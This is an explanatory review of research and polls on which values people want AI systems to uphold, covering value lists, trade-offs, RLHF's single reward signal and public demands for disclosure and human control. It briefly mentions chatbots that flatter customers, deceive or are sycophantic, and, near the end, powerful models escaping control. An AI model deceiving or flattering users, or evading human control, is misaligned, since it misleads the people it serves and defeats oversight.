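# Which values people want AI systems to uphold: the evidence from surveys, interviews and experiments

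## What it means to ask which values AI should uphold

Researchers have asked people in many countries which values artificial intelligence (AI) systems should uphold. In this literature, a desired value is a quality that people say an AI system should have or protect, such as truthfulness, privacy or fairness. Much of the work began as a check on experts. Companies, governments and universities published dozens of ethics guidelines for AI in the late 2010s, but Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, found little data on whether a representative public would prioritize the same values. They warned that their survey results do not establish what AI systems ought to do, a limit that applies to every study of this kind. If most people rank safety above autonomy, that is useful for a developer to know, but it does not show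 that the ranking is right.

### Four questions that polls often mix

Jakesch and colleagues described to their respondents a bank whose AI system scans loan applicants' data to predict who will repay, leading the bank to reject thousands of applications automatically. A pollster could ask whether the system should be able to explain a refusal, which is a question about values. The pollster could also ask whether people trust the system, or whether the law should require the bank to give reasons. Asking whether people want AI to make borrowing cheaper or quicker would concern the system's purpose, but not how it should behave in achieving that purpose.

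People's trust in AI is a poor guide to how much they demand of it. Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, surveyed 1,099 people in Germany about software for detecting tax fraud, and measured their trust in AI separately from their preferences about the software's design. About a quarter of respondents hardly changed their approval of a system whether or not it met principles such as fairness and privacy. This group trusted AI less (5.57 on a ten-point scale) than the people who wanted every principle met (6.05). The gap is small and comes from one country and one use of AI, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if distrust simply made people demand more. Researchers still use trust data as a stand-in for values because there is more of it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found so few direct studies across cultures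 that they used research into attitudes and trust as a partial proxy.

Questions about law are complicated because respondents may not know what the law already requires. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reported that American lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing a loan. In the European Union, a right to an explanation of automated decisions appeared only in a non-binding recital of the data protection regulation, after legislators had removed it from the binding articles. A person can value explanations and still see no need for another law. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), John Nelson argues that views of a new technology may change rapidly as people learn about it, while the values behind those views stay fairly steady. If so, polls on particular policy proposals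 go out of date faster than polls on values.

### Where the lists of values come from

Many surveys ask people to pick, rank or rate items on a list. Researchers have taken these lists mainly from reviews of ethics guidelines and from the psychology of human values.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), whose review later researchers rely on most, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI and sorted their contents under eleven headings. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, beneficence (doing good) in 41, and freedom and autonomy in 34. Trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity appeared in fewer. Each figure is the number of documents that mention a principle, so a passing mention counts as much as a whole chapter.

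Interpretability has no separate line in that table because Jobin and colleagues grouped it under transparency, with disclosure and communication. Truthfulness, honesty and accuracy appear neither among the eleven principles nor among the narrower codes beneath them, so people answering a questionnaire based only on this list could not choose truthfulness. Who wrote the guidelines also matters. Private companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. American and British bodies together account for 34, and no African or South American country is represented independently. Jobin and colleagues stopped searching in April 2019, well before most people had used a chatbot. They also found that guideline writers often used the same word to mean different things. Some understood autonomy as freedom to do things, such as flourish or take part in democratic decisions, and others as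 freedom from manipulation or surveillance.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) filled one of the gaps with a larger review, *Worldwide AI ethics*. They read 200 documents from 37 countries and identified 17 principles, including truthfulness. They defined it as giving true information and not deceiving people, so it includes honesty. It was still one of the least mentioned principles, and they judged that the rise of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) had made much of the guidelines' discussion outdated. Nearly two thirds of their documents date from 2017 to 2019, so the new heading probably reflects a wider search and finer sorting more than a change in guideline writers' views.

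The psychological source is Shalom Schwartz's work on what people pursue in their own lives. Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations, serve as standards for judging actions, and are ranked by importance. He distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Independence of thought is opposite order and the preservation of the past, and personal success is opposite concern for others. People can pursue opposed values at different times, but not in a single act, and they mostly become aware of their values when two of them conflict. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reviews findings from 82 countries that support the theory across cultures. Individuals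 differ a good deal in how they rank the values, but the average ranking is similar in most societies.

AI researchers have borrowed from Schwartz in two ways. Jakesch and colleagues used the format of his questionnaire, in which people rate the importance of each value with a short explanation beside it, but filled it with principles from the guidelines. They added system performance because developers care about it so much, and after four pilot studies they replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety" because participants had trouble with the original term. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) used Schwartz's values themselves, asking 112 people in seven countries how far AI assistants should align with each of 56 specific values from his theory. The list includes "honest", in the sense of being genuine and sincere, along with wealth and staying neat and tidy, but not interpretability.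 Schwartz derived his values from what people need to survive and live together, and it is hard to know what a respondent has in mind when rating tidiness in a writing assistant, although respondents could answer "irrelevant". Divided across four scenarios and seven countries, the sample also comes to only about four people per combination.

Either kind of list can make people seem to agree more than they do. Nelson observes in Issues in Science and Technology that nearly everyone supports fairness in the abstract, but people disagree vehemently about what is fair in college admissions.

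### What the words mean

Truthfulness means saying what is true, though some respondents use the word for reliable sources, balance or admitting doubt. Honesty means not deceiving the user. A chatbot asked whether a painkiller is safe to take with alcohol may pass on an outdated medical guideline and be wrong without deceiving anyone. It can also deceive the user by selecting true statements that leave a false impression. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) includes a list of principles for AI behaviour that divides honesty further, with separate entries for not lying, not being sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) and expressing uncertainty.

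Accuracy is measured over many cases. If the chatbot answers 930 of 1,000 such questions correctly, its accuracy is 93 per cent. For the bank's system, accuracy is how often it correctly predicts whether someone will repay. High overall accuracy does not help an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses. Some surveys use "performance" for roughly the same idea, though the wording Jakesch and colleagues gave respondents also covered usefulness and speed.

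Interpretability, or explainability, is how far people can understand how a system reaches its output. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues explain why it is sometimes hard to achieve in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A simple statistical model combines a few variables, so a bank using one could tell an applicant that two missed payments tipped the decision. A deep learning system may combine hundreds of variables in patterns that not even its engineers can follow. Nussberger and colleagues told their participants that "explainable" meant that people could know and understand, in non-technical terms, how the AI arrives at its decision. This differs from clear wording, since a chatbot can answer the painkiller question in two plain sentences while the process behind them stays opaque. In the open answers that Sepúlveda Coelho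 and Hale analysed, most requests under the heading of interpretability were for text that is easy to read.

Autonomy is even more confusing because the word can refer to the person or to the machine. Human autonomy is people's ability to decide for themselves without a system steering or replacing them. The chatbot respects it by explaining the risks and leaving the choice to the user, and the bank does so by giving applicants choices and some control over what happens to them. Machine autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving its decisions. The bank's system has much more of it if it rejects applications on its own than if it only advises a loan officer.

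Jakesch and colleagues asked about "human autonomy", specifying "human" after pilot tests so that nobody would think of self-driving cars. Kieslich and colleagues started from the same heading in the Jobin review but asked about nearly the opposite, "machine autonomy". They described it to respondents as "no human supervision", and a system got a green tick for it when no person oversaw its decisions. They reasoned that people might prefer this in tax investigations, where a human official could be biased or corrupt. They also call the attribute "limited machine autonomy" in places, although the description respondents read was of full autonomy. Strong support for "autonomy" would therefore mean support for keeping people in control in the American survey, but for taking them out of the process in the German one.

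Other researchers use "autonomy" differently. Nussberger and colleagues use it to distinguish an AI that decides from one that recommends, a condition they varied in an experiment without claiming that autonomy is good or bad. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's "autonomy" category had only four mentions among 1,500 respondents. A reader comparing studies by their labels would miss that many of those respondents wanted AI to leave decisions to the human, because the two researchers counted that wish as opposition to an "influential" AI, a category that also includes complaints about bias.

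### Ways of asking, and what each can miss

The simplest method is to have people rate each value separately, but respondents can then rate every value as very important. Kieslich and colleagues avoided separate ratings because they expected uniformly high scores. Jakesch and colleagues instead had people select five values out of twelve. This forces some choice and shows which values people put in their top five, but it doesn't distinguish a respondent's sixth choice from their twelfth. Neither method can detect a value that the researchers left off the list.

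Open-ended questions remove that limit. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied answers from people asked to write two to five sentences on how an AI should behave. The answers averaged 40 words. They treat these as "top of mind" preferences, so a person who did not mention privacy may still care about it a great deal. Researchers must then sort the answers, which takes more judgment than readers might assume from the percentages. When two people coded the same sample, their agreement was 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

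In a trade-off task, more of one value means less of another. Jakesch and colleagues asked directly whether developers should put privacy or performance first when the two conflict. Kieslich and colleagues used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate whole systems that differ in several features, and calculated from the ratings how much each feature mattered. Such tasks reveal priorities that are hidden when people rate each value separately, but the researchers decide which values conflict. Nussberger and colleagues note that interpretability reduces accuracy only sometimes, so respondents who accept that trade-off in a questionnaire have accepted a premise that may be false for the system they are asked about.

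Group deliberation gives people time and information before asking for their views. Van der Veer and colleagues studied two citizens' juries in England in 2019, each with 18 members. The jurors spent five days hearing expert witnesses, questioning them and debating, then voted on how to weigh accuracy against explanation. Nelson favours deliberation because considered positions shift less. However, 36 people make a small sample, and by the time they vote they know things that the public they represent does not.

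All of these methods record stated preferences, which are what people say they want, rather than revealed preferences, which are what their choices show. The two can differ, as when a person tells a pollster that sources matter but never opens one. Choices are also limited as evidence, because they rarely show people's reasons and people can choose only among products that exist. Nussberger and colleagues studied attitudes partly because few people in 2022 had access to AI systems that differed systematically in interpretability.

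Human raters' choices between pairs of answers directly shape how chatbots behave. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, which produces a model that continues documents and reproduces their biases. To turn it into an assistant, most developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called the preference or reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that a pick records neither the rater's reason nor the strength of the preference, and that averaging many raters into one reward model erases their disagreements. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, developers asked raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless,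 but then combined the judgments into a single reward signal, so the training did not distinguish between preferring an answer because it was true and preferring it because it was friendly.

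## Surveys that ask people to pick and rate values from a list

If a survey lists both honesty and friendliness, researchers can measure how much people value each one, which they cannot do with a single reward signal. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jakesch and colleagues published a survey that several later studies build on. It listed twelve values: privacy, safety, performance, accountability, fairness, transparency, human autonomy, inclusiveness, dignity, sustainability, social good and solidarity.

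The researchers surveyed three groups in the United States. The survey company Qualtrics recruited 743 people to match the census on gender, age, race, region and household income. Another 755 were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for AI systems. The third group was 175 AI practitioners, 156 recruited through an open call on Twitter and 19 through mailing lists at a large technology company. The researchers dropped everyone who failed more than one attention check, which left 516 people in the Qualtrics group, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners. The Qualtrics group lost nearly a third of its members, so it may match the census less closely than intended.

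Respondents first picked the five values they thought most important for AI systems in general. They then read about four systems in random order: the bank's loan system, a clinic's system that predicts disease and automatically adjusts thousands of treatment plans, a marketing company's system that selects advertisements, and a streaming service's system that recommends films. The researchers had started from 25 everyday uses of AI and kept four that people in pilot tests understood well, two with high stakes and two with low stakes. For these systems, respondents rated the importance of seven of the twelve values on a five-point scale, and said which value developers should put first when two of them conflict. Each person rated each value only once, for one system, so comparing a value's ratings for the clinic and the streaming service means comparing answers from different people.

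### What people picked

In the US-representative sample, 76 per cent of respondents put safety among their five values, and more than 60 per cent picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. All four figures are well above the 42 per cent expected if everyone had picked at random. Crowdworkers chose much the same values, though they picked accountability less often. Practitioners spread their picks more evenly. They chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

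Safety had an advantage because its definition was broad. Respondents read that a safe system "performs reliably and safely" and that its developers anticipate physical, emotional and psychological harm. They could pick it because they worried about a wrong diagnosis or about a system upsetting vulnerable users.

The question about transparency was in effect about interpretability, because the definition described decisions that people can understand and insight into why and how the system made them. Jakesch and colleagues do not list transparency among the values that passed 60 per cent.

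### Why ratings bunch near the top

The ratings look quite different from the picks. Jakesch and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict how respondents would rate the importance of each value. The model starts from a white man in the representative sample rating the bank's system, and adds or subtracts an amount for each change of group or system. The table gives some of these figures, on what appears to be a scale from 0 (not important) to 1 (extremely important). A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

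| Value | Starting point | Practitioners | Clinic | Streaming service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.83 | – | +0.04 | −0.12 |
| Privacy | 0.82 | −0.08 | – | −0.08 |
| Accountability | 0.82 | −0.10 | – | −0.18 |
| Fairness | 0.81 | −0.06 | – | −0.18 |
| Safety | 0.80 | −0.06 | +0.06 | −0.09 |
| Transparency | 0.77 | −0.09 | – | −0.16 |
| Human autonomy | 0.62 | – | +0.10 | – |

Six of the seven values start between 0.77 and 0.83. Safety, which people chose most often by a clear margin when they had to pick five values, comes fifth here, 0.03 below the top. This is a ceiling effect, in which most answers are so close to the top of the scale that there is little room to show which value matters more. It is easy to rate privacy as extremely important because the respondent can give fairness the same rating, and because the definitions describe each value at its best.

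When people must pick five values from twelve, a vote for safety uses up a place that dignity or transparency could have had. This spreads the values out but removes information about how strongly people feel. A respondent who cares only about privacy still has to name four more values, and one who cares intensely about all twelve has to leave seven out. Picking and rating measure different things, and they can give opposite results for the same group. Practitioners picked fairness more often than the public did but rated it as less important, because they gave most values lower ratings but ranked fairness higher relative to the other values.

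Human autonomy scored 0.62, well below the closely bunched scores of the other values, so its low ranking is the most reliable result in the ratings. Its score rose by 0.10 when the system adjusted people's medical treatment, the largest increase for any value in that scenario.

The ratings also depend on what a system is used for. Accountability and fairness both fell by 0.18 for film recommendations, while privacy fell by less than half as much. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports a similar pattern among users of AI systems, for whom justice and fairness mattered most in financial applications and avoiding harm mattered most in medicine. In that study, too, some respondents gave the principles little weight, with transparency, fairness, privacy and autonomy all weighted close to zero in one of the four groups of respondents.

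### When two values conflict

The third task in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues avoids the ceiling effect by making people choose between two values. The researchers searched earlier literature and found five pairs of values that can conflict. For each pair, they told respondents that the developers had realized the two values conflicted, and asked which should come first.

| Conflict | What respondents preferred |
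|---|---|
| Safety or human autonomy | Safety, in all three groups |
| Safety or transparency | Safety, in all three groups |
| Privacy or performance | Privacy, in all three groups and for all four systems |
| Privacy or fairness | Privacy, by a majority |
| Fairness or performance | An almost even split in the representative sample; practitioners leaned more towards fairness |

Whether people favoured fairness or performance depended partly on the system. Across the three groups, people favoured performance for the clinic and the streaming service, and fairness for the bank and the advertiser. A plausible reason is that a less accurate diagnosis harms the patient directly, whereas a less accurate prediction by a bank mainly costs the bank money, but the researchers did not report reasons that would confirm this or rule it out.

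How much we can conclude from the results on transparency and autonomy depends on how the questions were worded. In the transparency question, respondents read that reducing harm might require developers to keep the system's decision process opaque. Someone could prefer safety in that case and still want explanations where they do no harm. The autonomy question stated that reducing risks might mean limiting people's choices and control, and the preference for safety was weaker for film recommendations than for the bank. Still, transparency and autonomy also received the two lowest ratings, which is consistent with the trade-off results. The researchers did not ask respondents to choose between transparency and performance, a conflict that later experiments on accuracy and interpretability examine.

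### Differences of gender, race and politics

Women rated all seven values as more important than men did, by 0.03 to 0.07 on the same scale. Black respondents rated privacy, safety, performance and fairness higher than white respondents did, and the difference was largest for fairness, at 0.08. In the trade-offs, women were more likely to put safety before transparency, and black respondents were more likely to put safety before autonomy.

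Political leaning mattered most for fairness. Liberal-leaning respondents were 10 per cent more likely than conservatives to pick it among their five values and 15.5 per cent more likely to put it before performance. People who reported having suffered discrimination did not rate fairness higher than others did, and were no more likely to put it before performance, although they were more likely to put it before privacy. This surprised Jakesch and colleagues, who had expected personal experience to matter as well. Familiarity with machine learning made no measurable difference to the ratings. People familiar with user research, the study of how people experience a product, gave higher ratings to privacy, performance, fairness and transparency.

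These differences between averages are all small. For the ratings, R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a statistical model accounts for, ranged from 0.07 for autonomy to 0.15 for performance, even though the model included the system, the sample, gender, race, age, education, politics and experience. For the trade-offs, it was between 0.03 and 0.08. Knowing that a respondent is a woman changes the predicted rating by at most 0.07, while the prediction is typically off by 0.21 to 0.25. Two people with the same background who rate the same system will disagree almost as much as two people picked at random, so a developer could infer little about a user's values from that user's demographic profile.

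### Practitioners and the public

Jakesch and colleagues put the most emphasis on the gap between practitioners and the public. Part of it comes from who works in AI. Women made up 40 per cent of the practitioners and 52 per cent of the representative sample, and black respondents made up 2.2 per cent against 15 per cent. They calculate that these differences account for about 15 per cent of the practitioners' lower ratings. Practitioners were also twice as likely to call themselves liberal (52 per cent against 26 per cent), which accounts for about 27 per cent of the difference in views of fairness. In the model that adjusted for politics and other traits, practitioners did not differ significantly from the public in how they weighed fairness against performance.

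Most of the gap remains unexplained, and how the researchers recruited practitioners could have contributed. An open call on Twitter reaches people who follow the researchers or their colleagues, and these people may care more about fairness than the average engineer. The researchers also took respondents' word that they worked in AI.

Researchers have added little direct evidence since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical research, includes only four papers that explicitly compare how practitioners rank different principles. It reports that practitioners' priorities often differ from those of other groups, such as end users, citing two studies, one of them by Jakesch and colleagues. It adds that practitioners who accept a value in principle do not always put it first in their daily work, so even a good survey of their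 values might not predict what they build. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares 76 practitioners with 212 members of the public, but it asked about which AI tools people use, whether AI can be creative or conscious, and how AI affects society. It cannot confirm or overturn the 2022 result.

The study closest to a replication, Roberts and Zarrin's *From Values to Frameworks* (2025), had a much smaller sample and a different method. Roberts and Zarrin aimed to repeat the findings for practitioners and discover the reasons behind them. They interviewed eleven people who develop, market or sell AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision) for 30 minutes each about three dilemmas. In one, an agent that schedules field workers gives more jobs to people willing to work irregular hours, and so favours men, younger workers and people without children. The interviewer then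 raised the stakes step by step, for instance by saying that customers used the schedules to decide on bonuses and dismissals.

Roberts and Zarrin had expected their interviewees to weigh the twelve values against each other, but most very rarely did. Some reasoned about what the law allowed and what the customer wanted. A software engineer compared AI to a note-taking program, whose maker is not to blame if someone uses it to plan a robbery. Others considered technical safeguards and human review, and a third group appealed openly to right and wrong. Most people reasoned the same way in every dilemma.

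If practitioners seldom think in terms of "dignity" or "solidarity" at work, the values they pick from a list may reveal little about how they make decisions. The evidence is thin, however. The paper had only eleven interviewees, and it recommends that future researchers check whether different coders agree. It also quotes an engineering manager to illustrate the safeguards approach, but later describes the same manager as consistently focused on the customer. All the dilemmas concerned business products, which may have encouraged people to talk about customers.

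In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), other researchers gave the same tasks to 23 language models, which selected key values, rated them in context and resolved trade-offs. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of a US-representative sample and of AI practitioners. The models' answers were generally closer to the practitioners'. The models also rated the values as more important than either human group did, and in the medical context they rated most of them "extremely important", so ceiling effects evidently occur with models as well as people. In a fourth task, the models ranked software requirements that embodied the same values, and the rankings did not always match the values they had just endorsed. These results don't show whether the American public still has the priorities it had in 2022, which would require asking a new sample of people the original questions.

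### Truthfulness and the limits of the list

The twelve values did not include truthfulness. The nearest item was performance, whose definition mentioned accurate results and good "predictions, inferences or answers". Respondents who wanted AI systems not to deceive people could not record this, except perhaps under transparency. The omission was easy to miss because the systems in the four scenarios sort people or recommend things. None of them holds a conversation, so whether it might lie to its user hardly comes up. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore which other values some groups might have wanted to include.

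The ValueCompass list did include "honest". Shen and colleagues showed each of their 112 participants an AI assistant in one of four settings: healthcare, educational supervision, collaborative writing or financial support in the public sector. Participants then rated all 56 values from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The discussion of the results focuses on the values where people and language models differed most, such as "national security", which people often endorsed and the models largely rejected. It does not single out honesty as one of these values.

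"Choosing own goals", which the researchers also name as an area of disagreement, could mean that the assistant should help people choose their goals or that it should choose its own. Participants had strong views on the second reading. When the researchers asked an open question about which values AI should uphold, 28 participants wrote that it should remain subordinate to humans. Another 27 mentioned fairness or bias, 19 trustworthiness, 10 accuracy and 8 transparency, and some wanted AI not to spread misinformation. Several of these answers have no close match among the 56 values. Many participants also dismissed listed values such as wealth, religious devotion and an exciting life as irrelevant because AI is not human.

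The comparison with language models needs some explanation because its main number is easy to misread. The researchers put the same questions to five models, using eight versions of each prompt, and averaged the answers. They reduced every average, human or machine, to "agree" or "disagree" and measured the match with an F1 score. This score combines precision and recall. If it counts disagreements, as the researchers' coding suggests, precision is the share of the model's rejections that people also rejected, and recall is the share of people's rejections that the model also made:

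F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose people reject 10 of the 56 values and a model rejects 20, including 8 of those 10. Precision is 8/20 (0.40), recall is 8/10 (0.80) and F1 is 0.53. Yet the model matches people on 42 of the 56 values, or 75 per cent. The researchers used F1 because people agreed with far more values than they rejected, so a model that agreed with every value would have matched them on most of the list.

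The best average across the seven countries was 0.529, for a version of DeepSeek-R1, and the worst was 0.405, for GPT-4o-mini. These are small models or models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores do not describe current systems. Scores for individual countries varied more widely. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.685 for Germany and 0.255 for India, and every model scored lowest for India.

These results do not show that the models fit German values and not Indian ones. Each setting had only four people per country, so one person changing their mind can flip an average between "agree" and "disagree". Even with all 16 of a country's participants pooled, a finding that half of them endorse a value has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. That margin assumes a random sample, which volunteers on the recruitment website Prolific are not. The F1 score could also be lower for India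 simply because Indian participants may have agreed with more of the statements, leaving few rejections for a model to match. For example, if people rejected 3 values and a model rejected those 3 plus 17 others, the model would score only 0.26.

The choice of countries narrows the evidence further. Six of the seven are Western (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Canada and Australia), and the researchers looked for places with many English speakers. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) examined 44 papers with public surveys on AI and reflected on their own pilot in six countries. They concluded that such surveys are prone to Western assumptions in how they present ethical concepts, and translating a list would not remove that problem. Jakesch and colleagues expect that people outside the Western world would disagree even more sharply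 about which values matter.

### Honesty against politeness at work

One recent survey does cover honesty, and it keeps ratings from bunching at the top of the scale by putting opposing traits at the two ends. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers what an AI system should be like if it helped with tasks they knew well, such as preparing legal documents or setting prices. They asked 197 developers how they would design a system for the same tasks. Both groups rated twelve traits. The honesty item ranged from being polite, even if that means not being fully honest, to being sincere and straightforward. The interpretability item ranged from fast, automatic decisions without explanation to decisions that people can easily understand. Other items covered whether the system should be strict or tolerant, imaginative or practical,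 and open to challenge or final in its decisions.

Ranjit and colleagues' main finding is that workers want straightforward, tolerant and practical systems, while developers aim for polite, strict and imaginative ones. Most of the figures behind this finding come from a language model. The researchers had human ratings for 171 tasks, and to cover 10,131 they instructed GPT-4o to answer as a worker and then as a developer. In these simulated answers, politeness showed by far the largest gap between workers and developers. The gap was statistically significant in 16 of 19 economic sectors and reached 2.8 points on a five-point scale in manufacturing and other production work.

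The gap between workers and developers is smaller in the human ratings than in the simulated ones. The table shows the average gap on the same 171 tasks, with the human ratings first.

| Trait | Gap between people | Gap in GPT-4o's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable or fast and automatic | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| Straightforward or polite | 1.21 | 1.94 |
| Tolerant or strict | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| Practical or imaginative | 0.87 | 0.40 |
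| Open to challenge or final | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Comprehensive or simple | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Among real people, workers and developers disagreed most about explanation. These figures give only the size of the gap on each task, not its direction, so they do not show which group cared more about understandable decisions. Even the traits on which the researchers describe the two groups as aligned have gaps of more than 0.8. Some of that must be chance, because a task might have only three raters from each group, and differences in opposite directions do not cancel out. Allowing for chance, the gap between real people on politeness was moderate, and GPT-4o greatly exaggerated it.

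Ranjit and colleagues defend the simulation by showing that adding GPT-4o's ratings raised a standard measure of agreement among workers by 0.108. But agreement still rose by 0.079 when they shuffled those ratings at random, which removed any connection to the task. Nearly three quarters of the improvement would therefore have appeared without any understanding of what workers wanted.

The preference for straightforward systems remains in the human ratings, and it is some of the clearest evidence from a list-based survey that people value honesty in AI. But the honesty in question is bluntness at the expense of manners, and a worker could choose it just to avoid reading long, courteous paragraphs. The researchers recruited developers on Prolific, selecting people who used AI at least weekly and worked in coding, technical writing or systems administration. Many such people have never trained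 a language model, so we shouldn't conclude from their answers that AI companies want their products to deceive people. The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to their jobs: 62 per cent of the workers were women, compared with 28 per cent of the developers, and the workers were on average six years older.

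## National polls on disclosure, privacy and human control

National pollsters survey far more people than Ranjit and colleagues did, but they seldom ask what an AI system should be like. They usually ask what companies should have to do or what the government should forbid, so we have to infer people's values from the rules they support.

A Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 US adults, published in June 2026, is typical. According to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026), 75 per cent wanted to know when they were interacting with AI. Between 73 and 79 per cent, depending on the setting, wanted a legal right to deal with a real person. The wish for disclosure suggests that people value honesty, and the wish for a human option suggests that they value autonomy. This evidence is indirect, because a law of this kind binds the company but does not specify how the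 chatbot itself should behave.

### Disclosure and honesty

A customer-service chatbot that lets customers think it is a person deceives them, even if all its answers are correct. A disclosure rule would stop that deception but few others. The company could put a notice above the chat window and still train the chatbot to flatter customers or leave out the cheapest tariff. Customers also wouldn't learn from the notice whether the chatbot's answers were true or how it had reached them, so support for disclosure is poor evidence of how much people value truthfulness or interpretability.

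People can also want disclosure for reasons other than honesty. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of US adults think it extremely or very important that healthcare providers tell them if AI is used in their care. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, according to Healthcare Dive. When asked about particular tasks, 81 per cent wanted to know about AI that analyses scans or makes a diagnosis, 72 per cent about AI that takes notes during an appointment, and 56 per cent about AI that schedules one.

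The 25-point drop between tasks suggests that people object to more than deception, and that many want to know about the AI so that they can question a diagnosis or ask for a second opinion. Yet more than half want to be told even when the AI only books the appointment. That leaves almost nothing to question, so they seem to value openness for its own sake.

Support for disclosure is similar outside medicine. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 US adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Seventy-six per cent wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 76 per cent wanted companies to disclose when they use it to make decisions about customers, and 77 per cent wanted schools to disclose when they use it to evaluate students. Fewer than 6 per cent disagreed with any of these requirements, so most of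 those who did not agree took neither side.

### Privacy

A few pollsters ask about the conduct of AI tools. For *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov asked 1,082 US adult citizens from 1 to 5 April about a list of things an AI tool might do. Seventy-seven per cent objected to it identifying private individuals in images without their consent, while 7 per cent accepted it. Seventy-three per cent objected to AI recommending how people should vote. The voting result is fairly direct evidence about human autonomy, because the objection is to a system steering people.

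Privacy also came first when Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, asked where the government should act. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for the company in November and December 2025. Privacy (56 per cent) and child safety (52 per cent) were the only two of eight policy areas in which a majority wanted the government to play more than a minimal role. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI, though it also published the unflattering result that only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology.

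Support for privacy weakens when pollsters ask people to weigh it against security. Morning Consult polled 1,976 US adults on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. In *Americans Want Humans in Control of AI* (2026), 70 per cent agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Asked to choose between two opposing views of AI-powered mass surveillance, 54 per cent said it was too dangerous and 30 per cent said it was necessary for safety.

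*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll telephone survey of 1,397 US adults conducted from 19 to 23 March, found that 45 per cent supported the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes" and 44 per cent opposed it. The three questions differ in more than the mention of security, so we can't attribute the whole drop to that wording.

### The right to a human

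In the Johns Hopkins survey, support for a legal right to a human was 73 per cent for government services, 74 per cent for education and essential services, 76 per cent for legal proceedings, and 79 per cent for both medical and mental health care and cases where an AI "decides against you". People with such a right can still choose to use the AI.

The Rutgers researchers found wide support for forbidding AI to decide, a stronger measure because it removes that choice. They asked about hiring, parole, loans, college admissions and who should get a medical procedure first. In each case, fewer than one in ten people would let AI decide unsupervised, and between 45 and 54 per cent wanted no AI involved at all.

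One possible reason is that people think AI makes more mistakes. The Quinnipiac University Poll controlled for this by asking respondents to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81 per cent preferred to rely on both, 14 per cent on a human alone and 3 per cent on the AI alone. But the interviewers mentioned no drawback to using both, such as a longer wait or a higher bill, and did not say whose reading would count if the AI and the human disagreed.

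In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked people to make trade-offs between features of hiring systems. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of systems and asked which one in each pair they would rather face. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, an appeal to a human or an independent bias audit.

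Offering a human evaluation from the start raised the chance that a job seeker chose a system by 13 percentage points, as did offering a meaningful explanation. Having a human make the decision raised it by 27 points, nearly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent. Job seekers valued the human option about equally no matter how often the system erred, which suggests that people want it for reasons beyond correcting mistakes. But the job seekers were recruited online and do not represent the whole public, and choosing a human in this study meant no extra wait.

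### What "human control" can mean

The broadest demand for control comes from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), published in October, reports that about 8 in 10 US adults think it extremely or very important that the government ensure AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Respondents therefore distinguished between the items, whereas nearly every value scored close to the top in the ratings that Jakesch and colleagues collected.

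But people who agree on "human control" can want different things. Some may want an off switch, so that someone can always stop a dangerous system. The Los Angeles Times report discusses the result alongside the risk of powerful models escaping control, and one respondent, a truck driver, brought up *The Terminator*. Someone who wants an off switch might be content for AI to make millions of decisions alone, as long as a person could shut it down.

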